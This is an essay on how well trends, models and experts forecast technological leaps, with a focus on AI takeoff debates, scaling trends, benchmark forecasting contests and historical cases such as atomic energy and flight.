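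Ord (2026) proves a general version of this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If each trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, capability cannot become infinite by any finite date, however large each improvement is. Growth can still accelerate. An AI's capability could rise by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the month after, and so on indefinitely without reaching infinity. Ord thinks AI could plausibly shorten the loop until it reaches a practical minimum, after which growth would be exponential at a much higher rate and eventually flatten. An infinite value is not always absurd, though, since the average time between a machine's failures becomes infinite if the machine stops failing.

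The length of the loop already matters in the 17-month example. The ninth doubling would take only about 16 days, while training a leading AI model can take three months or more. A developer could keep to that schedule only by making each new model several doublings better than the last, or by continuing to improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

### The dispute over AI takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a useful tool to something far more capable than people. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one. That AI would already be very valuable, so the world would have started to change before the more powerful one arrived. Many companies would be competing to make any profitable improvement, so they would be unlikely to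 all overlook a large and cheap one. Christiano expects a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even this growth would be much faster than any in history.

AI Impacts argues, by similar reasoning, that the ease of copying software makes a leap bigger only if there already is one. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers without causing a leap, because it replaces a slightly worse one. Likewise, the first human-level AI would not cause a leap merely because its owner could run millions of copies at once.

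Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the slightly worse version may exist without being of much use. Human brains are larger than chimpanzee brains but similar in design, and chimpanzees have not built even a simple civilisation. Yudkowsky also compares AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. As long as each neutron led to slightly less than one new neutron on average, the reaction died away. One more layer, much like the others, raised the average slightly above one, and the reaction then grew by itself. On this view, a small improvement in AI could take self-improvement past the point where it sustains itself.

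AI Impacts replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for building civilisations. If someone had been trying to breed apes that could do science, there might have been many intermediate stages. Humans may also owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. This answer seems good for abilities that AI developers are trying to improve, but weaker for abilities that appear as a by-product of training for something else.

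The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008, and they disagreed mainly about whether a takeoff would happen within one project or across the whole economy. Hanson thinks that intelligence consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which thousands of organisations improve and trade with one another, so a single project would find it very hard to outgrow the rest of the world. But he does not expect the world as a whole to change gradually. The economy grew far faster after the invention of farming and faster again after the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks another such change could make it double in weeks or months. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks that a few insights into how to build a mind could put one AI far ahead of everyone.

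Tom Davidson, who modelled AI takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks the word "slow" has misled people about it. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's newsletter, illustrates the point with Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but not safe to ski down. Davidson predicted in 2023 that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected clearly superhuman AI within another year.

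A rough calculation shows how this could happen without any sudden insight. Suppose that 20,000 researchers now take two years to double the quality of AI software, which is 40,000 years of work. Suppose also that by the time AI matches human researchers, the easy ideas are gone and the next doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or 4 million years. The computers that trained the AI could run 100 million copies of it, which would finish the work within weeks. The figures are guesses and the calculation leaves out the bottleneck of experiments, but it shows that research can speed up even when it becomes a hundred times harder.

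### How strong is the case for a leap?

AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments that progress will be discontinuous around the time AI reaches human level, and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". It objected to the feedback argument because feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else, but said the argument could be strong if quantitative models of the present situation suggested very fast growth. The models published in 2026 partly meet this condition. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is for very fast growth after full automation, though Cunningham and colleagues put the loop below the threshold for now. The argument therefore deserves more weight than AI Impacts gave it, but it is still an argument for steady acceleration, which a count of discontinuities can miss.

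AI Impacts may also have dismissed another argument too quickly in its review. To replace a person, a machine must be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than the person at some parts. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car that is much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time it is safe enough to use. It replied that this happens whenever one kind of technology replaces another, yet leaps are rare. But its later study found that aircraft and missiles produced large leaps in this way, because they were already very fast when they could first cross the Atlantic.

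AI Impacts' better reply is that people usually combine a new technology with the old one and so get many of the benefits early. Drivers used computers to navigate long before any car could drive itself. The review concedes that the benefits of speed are harder to get early, because having a computer in the car does not make a human driver react faster. The same may be true of AI research. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research can go at most ten times faster, and if they have to do a hundredth, at most a hundred times faster. So the human share could shrink smoothly, as Christiano would expect, and most of the acceleration could still come near the end.

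## How far can trends predict a leap?

The causes of a leap are often clear only afterwards, so forecasters usually have little to use except the record of past progress. Extending the trend in that record cannot predict a departure from it, but the record can show how far a technology normally deviates from its trend, and therefore how large a deviation must be before chance becomes a poor explanation. Some researchers have also built models that include jumps as part of the trend.

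### Time or experience

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. Researchers now use the name Moore's law for any technology whose cost falls by the same percentage each year:

cost = a·e^(−μt)

Here t is the time in years, a is the cost at the start and μ is the rate of improvement. Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule for aeroplanes in 1936. In Wright's law, cost depends on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have made so far:

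cost = b·x^(−w)

Each doubling of total production then cuts the cost by the same percentage, perhaps because people learn by doing.

The two laws give different forecasts when production suddenly surges. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 percent. Under Wright's law, an order that raises total production tenfold should roughly halve the cost, however quickly the factories fill it, whereas under Moore's law the order makes no difference. A forecaster who trusted Wright's law and knew that a huge order was coming could therefore foresee a leap.

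*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. It used hindcasting, which means fitting each law to the data up to some past year and then forecasting the years that followed. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. It had more parameters to adjust, so it had probably fitted random variation in the data.

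Devendra Sahal, a scholar of innovation, had already explained why the two laws might perform alike. If total production grows by 30 percent a year, it doubles about every 2.6 years. If each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent, cost falls steadily by about 8 percent a year, as Moore's law predicts. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast is far off, the other's is usually off in the same direction and by a similar amount. Either law is therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary progress. But the data contain few abrupt changes in production, so they don't show whether a giant order can produce a leap.

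### How big a surprise is too big?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large the errors in a Moore's law forecast should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means it changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so one that raises the cost this year leaves it higher in every later year than it would otherwise have been.

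Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. Over τ years, their variances add up to K²τ. The forecaster has also had to estimate the average yearly change from only m past changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and an error in it grows in proportion to the number of years ahead, which adds K²τ²/m. The variance of the forecast error is therefore roughly:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

For solar modules, K is about 0.15. With ten past changes and a forecast five years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × 7.5, or about 0.17, and the standard deviation is 0.41. Since these are logarithms, one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.41, or about 1.5. The actual cost should be within a factor of 1.5 of the forecast about two times in three.

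When Farmer and Lafond made thousands of hindcasts for 53 technologies, the squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies. A good year tended to follow a good year, so the shocks did not cancel out as often as independent ones would. They corrected for this with a slightly longer formula. The table gives the factor that corresponds to one standard deviation, for K = 0.15 and m = 10:

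| Years ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| With the correction | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |

Suppose a solar module costs $100 and the cost has been falling by about 10 percent a year. The forecast for five years from now is $61. After the correction, two standard deviations are a factor of 2.9, so a cost below $21 would be surprising. It would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time. It would also be nearly 11 years ahead of the trend, just enough to count as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. That would be a reason to suspect a break in the trend, but about two in a group of 53 such technologies would be expected to do the same by chance.

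Progress in solar modules is unusually noisy. Technologies that improve quickly also tend to fluctuate more, and at any rate of improvement, a typical yearly shock is on average a little less than a year's worth of progress. For a technology with average noise, getting ten years ahead of the trend within five years is a surprise of about three standard deviations.

Changes of slope are harder to recognise. Because good years cluster, three or four in a row are weaker evidence of a faster trend than they seem. An earlier jump can also hide a later one by raising K, the measure of a technology's noise. DNA sequencing is the noisiest of the 53 technologies, with a K of 0.83. If its cost fell to one-fifth of the forecast after a single year, that would be less than two standard deviations from the forecast.

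The formula can identify a large leap but cannot give its probability. For solar modules, a hundred-year leap within five years would be about 19 standard deviations from the forecast. On this model that would effectively never happen, but leaps of that size have happened in other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found little sign that extreme errors were more common than their model implied, but their 53 series contain only about a thousand years of data in total. At one large leap per thousand years, the average in AI Impacts' trends, we would expect the series to contain about one. The series also record costs, whereas most of AI Impacts' leaps were in size or speed.

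Real forecasts would probably have been less accurate than the hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had clearly improved over their whole record, so they excluded nuclear power because its cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would keep improving.

### Technologies that advance in steps

In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis reported that many technologies stand still for years and then improve abruptly. With two statisticians, they later turned this observation into a forecasting model called Step and Wait, described in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012). The model estimates how large a technology's next improvement will be and how long it will take to arrive. It bases both estimates on the histories of that technology and others, and can account for factors such as the number of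 competitors. It gives an average wait of about 20 years for a 12 percent improvement in incandescent lamps, and less than two years for a ninefold improvement in fibre optics.

They tested Step and Wait on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries, by hiding the last five years of each record. Using only past performance, the model had a median error of 0.20 on their scale, against 0.24 for assuming no change, 0.27 for an S-curve and 0.45 for exponential growth. With the extra information, its error fell to 0.13. But on a second measure, which divides the error by the level of performance, this version did slightly worse than assuming no change.

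The results for individual technologies suggest why. Step and Wait was the best model for ten of the 25, and for five of those ten its error rounded to 0.00. Those five technologies probably did not improve during the five years, as the model had forecast. It missed badly on LEDs, laser printers and fibre optics, and its error for fibre optics was more than twice the best model's. So there is better evidence that it can forecast pauses than that it can forecast jumps.

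Sood and colleagues' results are consistent with the smooth curves of Nagy and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Nagy and colleagues used yearly costs, which often average many products and factories. Sood and colleagues recorded the performance of the best product on sale, which cannot change until somebody launches a better one. Such records should therefore show flat periods and steps. A step suggests a break in the trend only if it is much larger than the technology's earlier steps or comes much sooner than usual.

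### Faster and faster growth

Robin Hanson bases his view that the world economy could suddenly speed up again on its long-run history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he describes two million years of economic output as three periods of exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and each new period's growth rate was about a hundred times that of the one before.

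*Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) put the present doubling time at 15 years and the age of the present period at about a century. If the pattern continues, the next period would be due around the 2020s, because growth by a factor of 300 takes a little over eight doublings, or about 125 years. A hundredfold speed-up would then cut the doubling time to about eight weeks. But the forecast is fragile because it rests on only two transitions between three periods. Hanson's estimate of the next doubling time also changed considerably, from between one month and four years in 1998 to days in 2000, and he described the later suggestion as weak.

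Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same history could equally be one continuous acceleration rather than a series of separate periods. In that case, a hyperbola might describe it better.

The best-known hyperbolic forecast is about population. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. They argued that larger populations cooperate better and so grow faster. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five years. The choice of day was partly a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

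The population on this curve is nearly proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is the final date, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. In 1960 there were about 67 years left and three billion people, so the curve gives six billion in 1993, 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports on an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who notes that the curve did better than conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), it stayed accurate until about 1993. It then rose far above the actual population. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) compares the curve's figure of more than 25 billion people for 2020 with an actual population of about 8.2 billion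 in 2024.

Population growth stopped accelerating about thirty years before the totals showed a break from von Foerster's forecast. Growth peaked at roughly 2.3 percent a year in 1963. His curve implied only about 1.5 percent in 1960, so the population at first grew faster than forecast, and it took decades of slower growth to cancel that lead. By 1993 the curve implied 3 percent a year and rising. Someone who checked the growth rate would have noticed the problem long before someone who checked the total. The population researcher Joel Cohen told Popular Science, for *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right."

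Such an extrapolation would also have failed earlier. Birchenall calculates that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the beginning of farming would have expected population to reach today's level by the year 1000.

In 1993, Michael Kremer extended the population record back a million years. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, later fitted a model with random shocks to the history of economic output, which gives a range of possible dates instead of one. Roodman acknowledges that growth has slowed recently, but notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation and thinks nobody can be sure whether this one will. The slowdown is a serious problem for hyperbolic models, which predict that growth keeps speeding up. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes growth as roughly constant since 1900. The long record is some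 evidence that growth can accelerate again, but it is a poor guide to when it might.

### Where will an S-curve flatten?

Exponential growth cannot last forever either, so forecasters often fit an S-curve instead. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes the two commonest types, the logistic and the Gompertz curve, which both include an upper limit L. The logistic curve is:

Y = L / (1 + a·e^(−bt))

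Well below the limit, it is almost the same as an exponential. If E is the value that exponential growth would have reached, the logistic curve gives E / (1 + E/L). When E is 1 percent of the limit, the two differ by only about 1 percent. The table follows two technologies that both start near 1 and double every year, one with a limit of 1,000 and the other with a limit of 100,000:

| Year | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
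|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1,000 | 1.0 | 15.7 | 60 | 204 | 506 | 804 | 985 |
| Limit of 100,000 | 1.0 | 16.0 | 64 | 255 | 1,014 | 3,935 | 39,590 |

In year 6, the two curves differ by 6 percent. If the yearly noise is 15 percent, as it is for solar modules, nobody could reliably tell them apart. By year 16, one technology is 40 times as good as the other. The difference becomes obvious only when the weaker technology is near its inflection point, where an S-curve stops getting steeper. A logistic curve reaches that point at half its limit, which here is in about year 10.

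A forecaster who wants to know early where a trend will level off has to use something other than the curve. In an epidemic, the number of people who can still catch the disease sets a limit that doctors may know while cases are still doubling. An engineer may be able to calculate the top speed of a type of aircraft. But such a limit applies to one technology, and performance can keep rising if another technology replaces it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of technology, from propellers to turbojets and beyond, each of which improved until it reached its limits. An S-curve fitted to propeller aircraft could have predicted their top speed correctly but been far too low as a forecast of the airspeed record.

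### Plateaus forecast too early

Solar power is the standard example of growth that continued despite repeated forecasts of a plateau. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares actual installations with projections in successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Edition after edition projected that yearly additions would level off, but they kept growing. The United Nations made a similar mistake about countries with falling birth rates, repeatedly projecting that the decline was about to slow.

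The agency presents its projections as scenarios that depend on government policy, so a single miss would not mean much. A run of misses in the same direction is a reason to question the method before blaming bad luck. If a forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, five independent forecasts will all be too low only about 3 percent of the time.

METR measures an AI model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It had found that this horizon was doubling about every seven months. In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's own data made a plateau just as plausible. They fitted an S-curve to the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June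 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

There are reasons to doubt this date. Only three of the 15 models came out after it, so little data supports the bend. The fit also minimised squared errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR had used its logarithm. In a series that keeps doubling, the newest models have by far the largest values, so they largely determined the curve. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had not chosen its curve to minimise that error, and the three researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

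They also built a more elaborate model, in which a system's time horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began training models to do in 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve. Basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would do so in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. If this model is right, the steady exponential was partly a coincidence, because the boost from reasoning began to grow quickly just as growth in basic ability slowed.

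The simple S-curve forecast soon proved wrong. It put the inflection point in June 2025, and a logistic curve levels off at twice its value at that point, so the time horizon could never have exceeded a few hours at most. According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model released departed from the forecast plateau. By late 2026, the best models were often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

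Early results are a weaker test of the two-part model, because its forecasts matched the exponential's until July. The researchers also expected progress to flatten only if nobody found another breakthrough as important as reasoning. Their point is fair, because anyone who extends the exponential assumes that such breakthroughs will keep arriving. How often they arrive depends on AI research and cannot be determined from 15 points on a chart. The researchers called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were.

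Astral Codex Ten's examples are all forecasts that expected a trend to bend too early, so they do not show that forecasts of a bend are usually wrong. Von Foerster's curve failed in the opposite way, by extending a trend that later bent. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, progress over more than 11 years tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied, although few of their series were long enough to test this.

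For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its usual form, a trend that has lasted t years has a chance of t/(t + x) of lasting at least x more. If AI's present trend began in 2019, it is about seven years old, so it has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22 percent chance of ending within two. These estimates depend on the starting date, which is partly arbitrary. The rule also doesn't predict whether the trend will give way to a leap or a plateau.

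## How well have experts and forecasters foreseen leaps?

A forecaster who knows why a technology might leap does not need to rely on its trend. The atomic bomb was about seven thousand years ahead of the trend in explosives, yet a few physicists foresaw it years before anyone could build one. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. But other physicists who knew just as much about the atom thought its energy would never be useful.

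### Atomic energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because physicists in his laboratory had split nuclei by firing protons at them. A hit could release far more energy than the proton carried, but nearly every proton missed, so the experiment used much more energy than it produced.

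The speech irritated Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London who read about it in *The Times*. He looked for a process in which misses would not matter. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it and it can keep going until it hits one. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, one neutron could lead to two, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

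Szilard did not know which element would sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Beryllium and indium did not work, and in December 1938 he told the Admiralty that it need not keep up the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found the first evidence that neutrons split uranium. Szilard had worked out the mechanism five years earlier, but he could not have predicted when, or whether, a suitable element would be found.

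The next uncertainty was how much uranium a bomb would need. Early estimates for ordinary uranium ran to tons, too much for any aircraft. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, did the calculation for pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. A lump explodes only if enough neutrons hit a nucleus before they escape through the surface, so its radius must be comparable to the distance a neutron travels between hits. That distance is 1/(nσ), where n is the number of nuclei in each unit of volume and σ is the target area that each nucleus presents. Mass grows with n and with the cube of the radius, which gives:

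critical mass ∝ 1/(n²σ³)

Because σ is cubed, overestimating it by a factor of two makes the estimated critical mass eight times too small. Nobody had measured σ for pure uranium-235, and Frisch and Peierls guessed much too high. They estimated a critical mass of about 600 grams, but a bare sphere actually needs around 50 kilograms. Their estimate was about 80 times too small, but their conclusion was still right because an aircraft could carry either amount.

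Rutherford had judged the prospects for nuclear energy by the best method then available for releasing it. Szilard asked what a better method would have to do, and Frisch and Peierls asked how much material a bomb would need. Frisch and Peierls were also lucky that their forecast only had to be accurate enough to distinguish kilograms from tons.

### Flight and Clarke's two failures

The astronomer Simon Newcomb also reasoned from theory, and he reached the wrong conclusion. In the years before the Wright brothers' first flight, and again two months before it, he argued that a practical flying machine was unlikely without some new metal or new force. He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a machine increases its wing area fourfold but its weight eightfold, so each square metre of wing must lift twice as much. The geometry is correct, but Newcomb did not put realistic numbers into it.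 Lift also rises with the square of speed, so a machine that flies 41 percent faster can carry twice the weight on the same wing, and petrol engines were getting lighter every year.

For a while, Wilbur Wright forecast flight no better than others did, although he had better data than anyone. In a 1908 speech, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. Their glider had just produced much less lift than the published tables predicted. That winter they built a wind tunnel, tested well over a hundred small wings and found the errors in the tables. They flew two years after his prediction. Wright added that he had distrusted himself ever since and avoided all predictions.

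In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided mistakes of this sort into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. Newcomb is one of Clarke's examples. In a failure of imagination, the decisive fact is still undiscovered and the forecaster makes no allowance for it, as when Rutherford dismissed atomic power before anyone knew of fission. More careful arithmetic can prevent a failure of nerve. A forecaster can guard against a failure of imagination only by leaving some probability for unknown discoveries, and Clarke's distinction does not help in deciding how much.

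### Leaps that came late

Collections of mistaken dismissals make experts look worse at forecasting than they are because the collections leave out correct dismissals, such as those of perpetual motion machines. Confident forecasts of leaps that didn't happen are also easy to find.

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. Seventy years later, no fusion plant was selling electricity. Bhabha had as good a theory as Szilard, since physicists already understood that fusion powers the stars and had used it in bombs, but the remaining obstacles were different. Once Frisch and Peierls had their figure, the main obstacle to a fission bomb was separating enough uranium-235, which a government could make progress on by spending money. Controlled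 fusion required holding a gas at many millions of degrees, which turned out to involve a series of instabilities that nobody in 1955 had fully identified.

In 1958 the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Google's Sergey Brin suggested in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year. A few companies eventually ran driverless taxis, but they introduced them one city at a time.

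One experienced forecaster expects this pattern to continue. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI capability to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because a company with a working car must still deal with one regulator after another. (The institute studies forecasting, and a superforecaster is someone with an outstanding record of predicting events of many kinds.)

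### The MATH contest

Measuring how often forecasters are wrong requires forecasts written down in advance, preferably with probabilities, rather than anecdotes. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own yearly predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A hit rate of 48 percent could be excellent for bold predictions and poor for safe ones. Attaching a probability to each prediction shows how much a hit or a miss should surprise the forecaster.

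In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to forecast AI progress. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI would achieve on each of four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. One of the benchmarks, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored 6.9 percent on it. The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7 percent, but the actual score was 50.3 percent (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*).

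The forecasters had expected a score of just over 50 percent in 2025, three years later than AI reached it. Steinhardt had thought even the 2025 forecast surprisingly high. Google published the 50.3 percent result on the day the forecasts fell due, so the miss depended partly on timing. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the forecasters predicted 57 percent and the result was about 68. Both results lay in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was slightly faster than forecast on a video benchmark and slightly slower on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

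Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecaster could claim to be, which explains only some of the overconfidence. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a separate team with a strong record and no such limit. That team put only about a 25 percent chance on scores above 50.3 percent even in 2026.

A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that, instead of a trend, the forecasters could have used the record of early progress on other benchmarks. Early gains on a new benchmark can be very fast because few people have yet tried to do well on it. On an older language test called LAMBADA, scores had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. For MATH, the forecasters had results from only a couple of models, neither of which had used methods such as working through a problem step by step. With so little evidence, only a wide range of outcomes was reasonable.

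A year later the record was better. Steinhardt had made his own forecasts this time, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell comfortably within his ranges (*AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt, 2023). MATH accuracy had reached 69.6 percent, slightly below his central estimate. He ranked himself about level with the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus, and ranked both ahead of the Hypermind forecasters, whose MMLU forecast had again missed badly.

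### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who disagree about whether AI will arrive abruptly, looked for an event on which their predictions differed. They chose whether an AI could win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a difficult contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance and recorded Yudkowsky's figure as at least 16 percent.

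The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought it less likely still, while the specialists roughly agreed with Christiano. The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists, who made predictions and then tried to change each other's minds. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance of gold by 2025 and specialists 8.6 percent, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

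In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced language models that had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold.

Christiano had said in advance how to score the bet. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so he gained a factor of two in credibility, or one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only 0.92/0.84, a factor of about 1.1. The tournament's specialists gained a factor of 3.7 over its superforecasters by the same rule. None of this is much evidence by itself, because events with a probability of 8 percent do happen and Yudkowsky had also thought gold unlikely.

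Some people had been far more confident of a gold medal. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, one trader reported pushing the probability down from 58 to 40 percent soon after Christiano published the bet. A former olympiad medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest argued that gold might be easier than it looked, because a program could solve most geometry problems by turning them into algebra, and in a lucky year the other problems would also suit a machine. The medallist thought a specialised program could have scored 35 points out of 42 in 2015 without being able to solve the hardest problem.

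This was half right. The winning systems were language models, not specialised solvers, but the choice of problems did matter. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Christiano had put a 4 percent chance on an AI solving the hardest problem, and neither winning model solved it. The gold medal therefore refuted forecasts about gold more clearly than it refuted the forecasters' underlying views.

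Christiano had also said that a win would raise his probability of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. But he thought it would be weak evidence about whether trends are reliable, since few people had worked on the problem and there was hardly a trend to extend.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven problems. Grigori Perelman had solved one by 2003, and the other six were still open in 2025. In August and September of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its new Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them. In all, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public answered (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The experts' median was 20 percent by 2030 (AIgazine, *LEAP experts forecast 18%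 of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*) and 60 percent by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the six, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step, and it passed that check.

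If the experts' 20 percent is spread evenly over the years to 2030, it implies about a 5 percent chance of a solution by November 2026. Mathematicians had solved one prize problem in the 25 years since the prizes began. At that rate, the chance of another solution by the end of 2030 was about 19 percent. The median expert's forecast therefore almost matches the human record alone, assuming AI would have a part in whatever was solved. Individual experts may have reasoned differently, but as a group they expected almost no speed-up in mathematics from AI before 2030.

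Other forecasts were not much bolder. A copy of the Manifold market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* shows a 31 percent chance. A forecast listed beside isinlor's *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020) concerns the next solution by a human or an AI. Its median date was September 2031, with a one in four chance of a solution before October 2028.

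Whether a forecast proves accurate can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires that the AI work independently and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof may never count because Alpöge guided the approach, so the forecast could still turn out to be accurate, even though the question now seems irrelevant.

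Ajeya Cotra, a professional AI forecaster who came third among 421 people in a forecasting contest about 2025, made a related prediction in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Cotra listed five things that AI would not be able to do by the end of 2026, with about 80 percent confidence in each. One was to write, from scratch, a paper that a leading journal of mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. The guidance again leaves some doubt, but an AI that can do much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis could presumably write a publishable paper on something easier.

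### AI 2027 against events

Single events like these depend heavily on luck. *AI 2027* allows a broader test because it contains many linked predictions. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published this scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the group considered 2027 the most likely single year but not its median, so a later date would not by itself prove them wrong.

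AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the group's predictions for 2025 with what happened and concludes that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario puts superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after its publication. At 65 percent speed, those 32 months would take about 49, which would move superintelligence to the middle of 2029.

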